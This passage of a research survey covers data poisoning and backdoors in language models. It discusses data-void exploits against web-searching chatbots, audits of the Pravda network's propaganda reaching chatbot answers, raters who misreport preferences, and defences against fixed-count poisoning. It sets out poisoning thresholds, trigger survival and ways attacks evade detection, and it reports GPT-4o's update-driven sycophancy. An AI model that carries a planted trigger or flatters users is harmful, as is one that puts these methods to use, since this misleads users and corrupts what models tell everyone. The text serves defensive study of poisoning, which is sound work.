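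In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval and deliberately left out training. They set up 56 data voids in five subject areas and published one page for each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions that contained the void's key terms. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Leaving out the websites that were hardest for search engines to find raised the figure to 42%. The chatbots attached a warning to only 27% of the planted material they used or cited. Sceptical questions reduced the success rate slightly, though the experiment was too small to measure a modest effect.

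So a single page is often enough in retrieval, whereas 100 poisoned documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The 31% figure includes every appearance of the page, even those where the chatbot expressed doubt. It also applies only when something has led the user to ask about an obscure term.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the articles. One English-language site, for example, averages 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit's researchers suspect that the articles are meant for machines, and they call the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian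 networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found in its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, put the figure at 5%.

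| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Choice of claims | All spread by the Pravda network | 5 from NewsGuard, 5 matching obscure Pravda stories, 3 widely covered |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a note of caution | Confirming it |
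| Answers that repeat a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that link to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two studies' results differ by a factor of nearly seven in how often chatbots repeated the claims, but only by a factor of about one and a half in how often they linked to the network. This suggests that the chatbots found the network's pages about equally often in both studies, and that much of the disagreement comes from the questions and the scoring. NewsGuard used three styles of prompt: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request may be too compliant, but that tells us little about the Pravda network. The studies also tested different sets of chatbots.

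The sample in the Harvard journal study is effectively smaller than the number of answers suggests, because Alyukov and colleagues asked each chatbot each question eight times and usually got consistent answers. All 34 links to Pravda sites came from five of the 52 combinations of chatbot and question, and four of those five involved Microsoft's Copilot.

The links were more common on less widely covered topics, as local share predicts. They appeared in none of the 96 answers to the three questions on widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, but in 14 of 160 answers to the questions from NewsGuard and 20 of 160 answers to the questions that matched obscure Pravda stories. Only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim, though ten others presented the reports as conflicting.

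Both audits are evidence about retrieval. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, only weeks before NewsGuard published its results and too recent for the model to have learned it in training. Alyukov and colleagues left web search available and based their questions on Pravda stories that were one to three months old. NewsGuard also says the network saturates training data, but its audit does not test that.

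### Scarcity or manipulation

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids rather than grooming. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links on every kind of question. But planted pages should have a large effect only where there are few others, so successful grooming would also produce links mainly on obscure questions. Data voids and grooming can both be part of the explanation, since manipulators can fill a void with their own pages.

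They concede that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting voids. There is also some evidence of intent from elsewhere in Russia. Leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions, included about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "teach" six AI platforms, according to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The documents do not show that the plan worked.

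Research on a data void can help fill it. In an informal test that the University of Technology Sydney published in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two false claims from NewsGuard's tests and linked to fact-checkers. Anyone who repeats the 2025 questions today gets different search results, so a lower rate of repeating false claims would not prove that chatbots have become more careful.

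### Audits from 2026

Later audits have found rates from 7% to 71%, and the choice of topics probably explains much of the range. The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), in which the Global Disinformation Index asked about subjects where it had already found data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

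InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from another Russian outlet. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% refuted them.

The lowest rate comes from the German broadcaster NDR. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two of NDR's 30 queries, although NDR found that the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years. NDR counted citations while the other two audits counted claims, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, 800,000 articles did not give the network much control over chatbots' answers in general.

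All three findings concern what chatbots say or cite in their answers, and the Global Disinformation Index explicitly describes retrieval. None of them separates the effect of training from that of retrieval. Researchers could do so by asking the same questions with web search switched off, and by comparing models trained on data collected before the network began publishing with models trained on data collected afterward.

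The closest thing to evidence for the training route is indirect. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia editors citing Pravda sites as sources, and developers train models on Wikipedia. The investigators ask whether these citations affect models but do not measure the effect.

Publishing in dozens of languages may also help the network less in training than its output suggests, because repeating a fact in another language hardly helped Gaber and colleagues' models learn it. The 250 poisoned documents taught models to write gibberish after a trigger. Volný's article cites them as proof that so few documents can put information into a model of any size, but a false claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with everything else people write about the war.

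### Popular topics

A data void gives a few sources control over a topic only while others neglect it. Manipulators can avoid competition by steering people towards unusual wording, but they then influence only the people who use that wording. Voids created by breaking news close as journalists publish. A void can still cover a whole language, as it did with Scots.

A small amount of text can sometimes have a large effect even without a data void. The web contains plenty about Boeing and Airbus, yet in Graf and colleagues' small models, a slant towards one of them depended more on the amount of planted text than on its share of the data. If larger models behave the same way, planted text could also shift their answers on topics that many people write about.

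## Do poisoning results apply to ordinary people who misreport their preferences?

Most contributors are not attackers, but a principal who rates answers may shade her ratings, for example so that a chatbot speaks more kindly of her religion or her profession. The argument that the poisoning experiments apply to her goes like this:

1. A few hundred poisoned examples can change a model's behaviour, however small their share of the data.
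2. A principal who misreports her preferences adds the same kind of example.
3. So a few hundred false reports from one principal can change what the model tells everyone.

There is fairly good evidence that a few poisoned documents can change a language model, within the sizes tested, and weaker evidence that a few poisoned ratings can. It is doubtful that these results apply to ordinary people who misreport their preferences. An attacker writes the poisoned examples, picks a cue that nobody else uses, and wants the effect to stay hidden. People who misreport their preferences often only choose between two given answers, care about questions that other people rate too, and may want the effect to appear in every answer.

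### One rater among 10,000 and one among three

Suppose 10,000 people compare the same two answers to a common question, and 6,000 of them prefer answer A. A reward model that fits these labels predicts that a person will pick A 60% of the time. If one of the 6,000 switches her label, the figure becomes 59.99%, a change equal to her one-in-10,000 share of the labels.

The same rater also compares two answers about an obscure religious order, and only two other people rate that pair. Each label is therefore a third of the total. If the other two raters disagree with each other, her choice decides whether 33% or 67% of the raters prefer a given answer.

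Many systems mostly give the answer that scores higher, so a label's influence also depends on how often it decides which answer is ahead. If opinion is evenly divided, one label has about a 0.8% chance of deciding this among 10,000 raters and a 50% chance among three. If 60% of people favour A, the chance is still 48% among three raters but practically zero among 10,000.

A rater who misreports her preference on a rare question is much like an attacker who uses a trigger, because hardly any other rater contradicts her. But she has supplied only one label, while Hillel and colleagues' simulated user cast 100 to 200 votes. To change the model, a rater needs to supply a large share of the labels on that kind of question, and enough of them for the model to learn from.

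### How large a group has to be

People who share an interest can supply those examples together. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups, such as freelancers, who agree to alter their data so that a platform's model treats them better. It describes its approach as "decidedly not adversarial" because the members are pursuing their own legitimate interests, which differ from the firm's.

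In their model, a group makes up a fraction α of the population, and each person contributes one item. Members add a signal to their items, such as an unusual piece of formatting in a résumé, and give all of them the same label. Let ξ be the fraction of ordinary items that already fall within the set of inputs carrying the signal. The group's success S is the chance that the trained classifier gives the group's label to an ordinary item once someone adds the signal to it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the theorem for a classifier that always picks the most common label for an input:

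S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ

To prove this, let p\*(x) be the frequency of input x among the group's items and p₀(x) its frequency among everyone else's. The group can lose at x only if α·p\*(x) is no larger than (1 − α)·p₀(x). Summing over all the inputs where the group loses shows that those inputs make up at most (1 − α)/α · ξ of its items.

For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, the theorem guarantees the following.

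| How common the signal is among other people's items | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | practically none |

The theorem uses shares, but it is easy to restate in counts. If the group supplies k items and other people supply c items with the signal, the bound becomes

S ≥ 1 − c/k

As with local share, the size of the dataset has no direct effect. But on a common question, c grows with the dataset, so the group has to grow too. To be sure of 90% success, the group has to supply ten times as many items on the question as everyone else combined.

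The theorem guarantees only a minimum effect, and a group can do better when other people disagree among themselves. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) extends the theorem to finite datasets and includes a term for the resistance from non-members' data. Planting a signal is harder when items that carry the signal have other labels much more often than the group's label.

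Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, training a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with IT skills. When a group could change both the text and the tag, it reliably controlled the model with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target tag, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, it could not reliably make the target tag the model's top prediction.

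They also write that a lone individual is "largely powerless" when data are plentiful. This is consistent with the finding about 250 poisoned documents. Each person in their model supplies one item, so a single author of 250 documents counts as a group of 250.

Suppose that joining a group takes effort q, measured as a fraction of the benefit, and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate S is greater than q/(1 − γ). With q = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, nobody has a reason to join until the group succeeds more than 40% of the time. Reaching that rate could take thousands of people on a common question, while a handful may be enough on a rare one.

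### Choosing between given answers

The freelancers who could change only their text had to alter far more résumés. A rater, by contrast, controls the label but not the text, so she cannot introduce a cue and can affect only what her assigned comparisons cover. Users who write their own prompts, like Hillel and colleagues' simulated user, have more freedom.

The poisoning experiments also don't show what a rater gains by lying, because they compare a model trained on false data with one trained on clean data. To measure her gain, we have to compare the effect of her false labels with that of the honest labels she would otherwise have given. If she prefers B and the only choice is between A and B, her honest label already helps her most.

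A rater can gain influence by exaggerating her preference. If she mildly prefers B, she might honestly choose B in 60 of 100 similar comparisons and A in the other 40, which gives B a net lead of 20. If she always chooses B, the lead is 100, five times as large.

A rater can also help her favourite answer by labelling its strongest rival worse than answers she thinks are bad. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the usual training on pooled ratings implicitly works like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people rank it above the others, so these labels lower the rival's score.

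*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) works out how much harm one rater can do by misreporting their preferences. In its model, each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The comparisons are fixed, so raters can misreport only through their labels. The system estimates each rater's weights and picks the answer with the highest average value across raters.

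Their simplest example has two raters and two answers. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about warmth (the feature names are added here for illustration). Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
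| Rater 1's value if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if rater 1 pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the system picks A. If rater 1 consistently labels warm answers as worse, the system picks B, which raises her benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces rater 2's to zero. Similar misreporting also works against a system designed to protect whichever rater is worst off.

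In a second, much more extreme example, all the raters except one like answer A. The remaining rater would get a tiny benefit from answer B, which also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. She pretends to care about that feature as strongly as the system allows, and the system chooses B, which is almost worthless to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

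The example depends on how weakly the others care, since their preferences for A add up to just the maximum strength that one rater can report. With 10,000 raters, each of the others' preferences must be about 1/9,999 of the maximum, so their labels would be close to coin flips. If each preference were a hundredth of the maximum, the others would outweigh her by about 100 to 1. With three raters, she wins as long as the other two preferences are each less than half the maximum, which could easily happen.

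### What it costs to remove the incentive

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the achievable benefit. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which states that a strategyproof rule can only follow one voter's favourite, choose between two fixed options, or draw lots among rules of these kinds.

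Suppose three raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to all of them. The compromise gives a total value of 2.97, while a rule that follows one rater's favourite gives about 1.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule, one under which raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. The rule picks a rater at random and adopts her favourite answer. If a question has k raters, one rater's report can change the probability of any answer by at most 1/k. Her influence on every question is therefore proportional to her share of the panel, which is still a third when there are only three raters.

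Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the raters' weights for each feature instead of the average, with an adjustment for uncertainty. If two raters report weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the median stays between those values whatever a third rater reports. When the system can adjust each feature of its answers independently and knows the reported weights exactly, a rater gains nothing by lying. When it has to estimate the weights from n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, if the comparisons cover the possible answers well.

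The paper proves these results for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and does not test the method on a language model. The method also needs enough labels from each rater to estimate her weights separately, and developers are least likely to have enough on rare topics.

### Opinions that nobody hides

Graf and colleagues' study of planted comments is the closest experiment to the case of someone who states an opinion openly and wants it to appear everywhere. The slant they planted had no trigger. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one company, mixed 40 into the training text and kept 20 for testing.

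Before instruction tuning, the number of poisoned tokens predicted the effect better than their share of the training data did. After tuning on clean chats, neither predicted it better than the other. The table shows how much more the poisoned models still preferred the promoted company than clean models did, in percentage points.

| Model size | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
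| 65 million | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Neither the share nor the number of poisoned tokens explains these results by itself. Each column holds the share fixed, yet the effect in the last one falls from 7.4 to 2.6. The 65-million model at 0.1% and the 709-million model at 0.01% both saw nearly three million poisoned tokens, but their effects were 7.4 and 2.7. In the two largest models, a hundredfold increase in poison made almost no difference after tuning. With only 20 test items per pair of companies, differences of a point or two mean little.

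The passages in the table had labels marking a user and an assistant, which ordinary comments lack. Passages without labels worked nearly as well before tuning, but after tuning they had essentially no effect on the largest model (−0.3 points).

Poisoning also takes far more text than most people write. The planted comments averaged about 38 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so the lowest dose for the largest model corresponds to about 10,000 comments. Graf and colleagues' estimates imply that about 4% of comments on pages that accept them would survive text extraction and filtering. An author would have to post about 260,000 comments to get an 11-point shift that mostly disappears in tuning.

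Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, and a plainly stated opinion survives this much more often than a backdoor does. When Graf and colleagues rewrote documents this way, 65% of the slanted claims survived, while a trigger string survived in only 7% of the documents that contained it.

### Common questions and neglected ones

For questions that many people rate, the poisoning experiments are a worst case with little bearing on an ordinary rater. The attackers chose their cues and sometimes the most effective pairs to flip. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip far more pairs.

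Many sincere people who lean the same way can have a much larger effect on common questions. After an update made GPT-4o too eager to please its users, OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers even when nobody misreports their preferences, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift.

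On questions that few people rate, the experiments are a better guide to what a minority with a stake in the outcome could do. The choice of raters can matter on these questions even if all of them are sincere. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters from its data reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful.

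Suppose that twelve members of a small religious movement each rate 20 comparisons about it, always choosing the more flattering answer, and that other people supply 60 ratings on the same subject. The twelve supply 80% of the ratings on that subject, but only 0.24% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. Rando and Tramèr needed about as many labels as the twelve's 240 to distort a reward model, though their poisoned examples contained a trigger and faced no opposing labels.

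The reward model might then favour flattering answers about the movement, although reinforcement learning might not pass such a small distortion on to the chatbot. The developer could not tell from the labels whether the twelve raters were exaggerating or sincerely admired their movement. If nobody else had rated the subject, the effect would be much the same either way.

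## Defences that assume a poisoned percentage

Many defences against poisoning work only if the poison makes up a noticeable percentage of the data. If an attacker supplies a fixed number of documents, that percentage falls as the dataset grows. A defence may therefore do well in a laboratory test, where researchers often poison 5% or 10% of a class of images, and fail on a real training set.

### Adding clean data

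Dilution relies on a contributor's influence shrinking as other people's data grow, so it does little against backdoors, where the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly changes. Souly and colleagues add that a larger dataset can help the attacker, since a developer who collects more of the public web also collects more pages that an attacker could edit.

Clean data is more useful when it covers the same inputs as the poison. Suppose a contributor has written 250 documents on a topic where other people have written 50, a local share of 83%. To reduce that share to 10%, the developer needs 2,250 documents from other people. A developer who knows which topic is affected can look for the additional 2,200, but one who doesn't would have to make the whole dataset 45 times larger, assuming the same mix of topics. With a backdoor, the developer doesn't know the trigger, so they can't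 search for clean documents that contain it.

### Removing outliers

Before a neural network produces an answer, it turns the input into a long list of numbers called a representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that the representations of poisoned images tend to stand apart from those of clean ones, even when the images look ordinary. Their method finds the direction in which the representations of all the training images with one label vary most. It then removes the images furthest from the average in that direction, and the developer retrains the network.

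The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 250 poisoned images in the training set, the network misclassified about 90% of test images that carried the trigger. The method removed most of the poisoned images, and often all of them, which brought the misclassification rate to within one percentage point of a clean network's.

Those 250 images were 5% of the images with their label, and the method's guarantee depends on that share. Let e be the poison's share of the group, Δ the distance between the average poisoned and the average clean representation, and σ the ordinary spread of the data. The poison adds about e·Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is small compared with σ², the direction of greatest variation reflects some ordinary difference between clean items, and the scores reveal nothing about the poison. Tran and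 colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/e

The method is guaranteed to work at a share of 5% if the averages are at least about 11σ apart, and for 250 documents in 100 million if they are at least about 1,550σ apart. It may also work at smaller distances. But with a fixed number of poisoned documents, the distance that guarantees success grows with the square root of the dataset's size.

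A developer could raise the poisoned share by sorting documents into small groups. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into a group of 5,000, they would again make up 5% of it. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would probably not all fall into one group, because each began with a randomly chosen piece of ordinary text.

Outlier removal is unreliable even when the poisoned share is high. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested SPECTRE, a later method that also looks for directions in which poison stands out. They used four backdoor attacks that poisoned 10% of one class of images. After SPECTRE cleaned the data, the backdoors still worked on 12%, 56%, 76% and 90% of test images with the trigger. Without a defence, they worked on 90% to 94%.

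### Guarantees for a tolerated fraction

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that some defences require the developer to choose in advance what fraction of the data to reject. A developer who chose 0.1% for a dataset of 100 million documents would discard 100,000 of them to catch 250 poisoned ones, and might still miss those if they looked ordinary. The defences tested in that paper failed when attackers kept the poisoned points close to the clean ones.

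Other methods guarantee a small error as long as the poison stays below some fraction of the data, such as 1%. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, this condition becomes easier to meet as the dataset grows. The guarantee still holds, but if it covers average error, it does little to rule out backdoors, because a model can have a small average error and still write gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

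### Voting among separately trained models

A defence can also guarantee that an answer will survive a fixed number of poisoned items. The developer splits the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice and has the models vote on every answer. Each training item belongs to one slice, so changing it can change only one vote. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so an answer with a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes will stay the same whichever k items an attacker changes. An answer needs a lead of 501 votes to be guaranteed against 250 changed items, whatever the size of the dataset.

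*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method from classifiers to models that write text. This is harder because changing one word affects all the words after it. The paper also distinguishes a guarantee that the text will not change at all from a guarantee that it will not become a particular harmful text.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on the next word, with 600 votes for one harmless word, 390 for another and 10 for a harmful one. The lead is 210 votes, so the winning word is guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker changes up to 104 items. But to make the harmful word win, the attacker must change 324 items, taking votes from both harmless words until each has at most 333.

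In their fine-tuning experiments, Ghitu and Wicker guaranteed that an agent's commands would remain valid if up to 0.5% of the dataset were changed. The voting also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

A lead of 501 votes requires at least 501 models to answer every question. Splitting Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens among 501 models would give each about 30 billion, enough for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The models would also lose rare knowledge, as Feldman's argument predicts. A fact that appears in 100 documents can reach at most 100 of the 501 models, so it could never have the protective lead of 501 votes and would often lose the vote.

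Someone who wrote 250 documents could influence up to 250 slices. If the developer knew who wrote each document, it could put all of each contributor's documents in one slice, so that each contributor controlled only one vote.

### Spot checks

A developer can read a random sample of the data and look for poison. If the sample is a fraction f of the dataset, the chance that it contains at least one of 250 poisoned documents is

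1 − (1 − f)^250

This depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. The work of reading the sample, however, grows with the dataset. The table is based on the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model. Its last column assumes that reviewers recognise 14% of the poisoned documents they read.

| Sample | Tokens to read | Contains at least one poisoned document | Contains at least two | Reviewers recognise at least one |
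|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 260 million | 22% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 1.3 billion | 71% | 36% | 16% |
| 1% | 2.6 billion | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| 2% | 5.2 billion | 99% | 96% | 50% |

A 1% sample is 2.6 billion tokens, or about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to finish it.

If the developer reads a fixed number of documents instead, the share matters again. With poison at 0.1% of the data, a random sample of about 4,600 documents has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned document, however large the dataset. With 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, the same sample has a chance of about 1%, and the developer would have to read about 1.8 million documents to raise it to 99%.

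The 14% comes from an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and slightly altered pixels. Poisoned documents may be easier or harder to spot than these images. A reader would notice several hundred random tokens, but a plausible article that favours one aircraft maker looks like thousands of honest ones.

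Automatic filters can read every document, so they are limited only by how well they recognize poisoned ones. They don't have to catch every one, because an attack needs a roughly fixed number to succeed. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. An attacker can respond by publishing more. If a developer rewrote documents as Graf and colleagues did, so that only 7% kept the trigger, an attacker would need about 3,600 documents for 250 to keep it.

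Spot checks are more practical in fine-tuning. If a contractor wrote 100 bad demonstrations among 5,000, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and the developer could feasibly read all 5,000.

### Searching from a few confirmed examples

Han and colleagues designed SAGE to find the remaining poisoned examples in a dataset once an expert has confirmed a small set of examples as clean or poisoned. SAGE removes each training image that resembles the confirmed poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones. It measures resemblance with a network trained on a separate collection of images, so the poison can't affect the comparison.

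On CIFAR-10, the confirmed set had 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. In attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the network misread one chosen image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and also removed 0.5% to 1% of the clean ones. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE was weaker against backdoors, reducing their success rate from 90–94% to 13–46%. On a second image collection, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

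Using SAGE does not require knowing what share of the data is poisoned, but someone has to find the two poisoned examples it starts from. In this experiment 1% of the images were poisoned, so an expert checking at random would find two after about 200 images. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the expert would have to check about 800,000. SAGE is therefore more useful after an incident has exposed part of an attack. Han and colleagues tested it only on images, and the clean examples had to cover every class to keep SAGE from removing far more clean data. Such coverage is easy with ten classes but much harder with web text.

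When the poisoned share is tiny, developers can more easily collect clean examples. Many other defences need a set of examples known to be clean, and Han and colleagues report that some collapse even when less than 1% of that set is poisoned. If only 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, 1,000 documents chosen at random have a 99.75% chance of all being clean.

### Looking for the backdoor in the model

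A working backdoor must have changed the model, however small the poison's share of the training data. Developers can therefore examine the trained model instead of the data.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that nobody else can work out if the rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a rule would be like a digital signature, which only the owner of a secret key can produce. But the model learned the rule by training on those examples, so a developer with as many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can run the same training and learn it too. The proof, which also covers poisoned preference pairs, compares the attacker's number of examples with the developer's, so the poison's share of a larger dataset doesn't affect the result.

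Experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with the proof. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the developer's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and neither side did better than guessing. When the trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that all had to appear, the developer needed between one and about three times as many examples as the attacker.

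The result concerns reconstruction, not detection, so the developer must already have examples that set off the backdoor, perhaps from an incident or from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing tool that searches for triggers. When the trigger had one or two phrases, this worked about as well as using true labels, but it mostly failed when the trigger had ten. The proof does not cover attackers who edit the model's parameters directly.

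*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger without any examples or running the suspect model. The method subtracts the parameters of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the difference acts on that token in the early layers. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each score with scores from about five clean fine-tuned models and reports the token that stands out most.

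Khilar trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city whenever a certain phrase came before the question. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the method for finding triggers ranked a token from the real trigger first out of about 50,000. In a smaller test, it identified the trigger in all three models when it compared them to clean models, and in none of them without that comparison.

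Every poisoned dataset in these experiments had the trigger in 12.5% of its examples, and no model had more than about 500 million parameters. The method may not work on larger models. Khilar cites another detector that reads parameters, whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attackers who know Khilar's method can also evade it without weakening the backdoor.

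The method can't find a backdoor that was already in the original model, because subtracting that model's parameters removes the evidence. It therefore doesn't help with poisoned pretraining data unless the developer has a clean model to compare against.

### Later training on clean data

Clean data weakens a backdoor more when the model trains on it after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. Later training on clean data nearly removed a backdoor that Llama had learned in fine-tuning, however many poisoned examples the model had seen, but backdoors learned in pretraining can fade slowly or survive.

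This defence doesn't depend on the poison's share of the data, but it needs a long stretch of training on data free of poison. If poisoned documents are scattered through the pretraining data, the clean stretch can't begin until fine-tuning. Training that targets the implanted behaviour is faster. To do this, a developer who has recovered the trigger could add examples in which normal answers follow it.

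| Defence | What it assumes | Verdict when the poison count is fixed and the data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Adding general clean data | Influence falls with share | Does little against backdoors, but works better if the new data cover the same topic |
| Removing outliers | Poison forms a visible group | The guarantee weakens with the square root of dataset size |
| Tolerating a fixed fraction | Poison stays below that fraction | Remains true, but a limit on average error does not rule out a backdoor |
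| Voting among models trained on separate slices | A large enough lead in the vote | Holds for a fixed count, but is expensive and loses rare facts |
| Reading a fixed number of documents | Poison has a noticeable share | Fails |
| Reading a fixed percentage | Reviewers recognise poison | The chance of finding poison holds steady, but the cost grows with the data |
| SAGE | Someone has confirmed a few poisoned examples | Useful after a discovery, though tested only on images |
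| Reconstructing the trigger rule (Kaneko) | As many labelled examples as the attacker used | Does not depend on share, but cannot show that a backdoor exists |
| Reading the trigger from the parameters (Khilar) | A clean original model and about five clean fine-tuned ones | Works on small models, but untested at low shares and open to evasion |
| Later clean training | A long stretch of clean data after the poison | Does not depend on share, but can be slow unless it targets the behaviour |

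## Auditing a contributor's actual influence

A developer can try to measure how much a contributor changed the model, whatever the contributor's motives, instead of inferring it from their share of the data. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. In small experiments, the best of them agree closely with the results of retraining the model without some of the examples. But they all require the auditor to choose an output to examine, and an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no reason to choose the output it controls.

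### Leaving a contributor out

The most direct measurement takes two training runs, one on all the data and one without the contributor's items. The auditor picks a number f to measure in both models, such as the probability of recommending a certain printer. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call the difference the leave-group-out effect:

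effect of removing S = f(model trained without S) − f(model trained on everything)

S is the set of the contributor's items. If the full model recommends the printer 60% of the time and the model trained without S recommends it 45% of the time, the effect of removing S is −15 percentage points.

Two training runs on identical data also give slightly different models because the starting parameters and data order are random, and this noise can hide the effect of a single item. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 sequences from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out one sequence.

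Averaging over seeds shows the average effect of a contributor's data on models trained the same way. A company that has already released a chatbot may instead want to know how the data changed that particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) addresses this question by fixing the starting parameters and the data order, so that the removed items are the only difference between the runs.

### The influence function

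Retraining once for every contributor is too expensive for a large model, so most methods estimate the result. The usual estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. For a single item z, it gives

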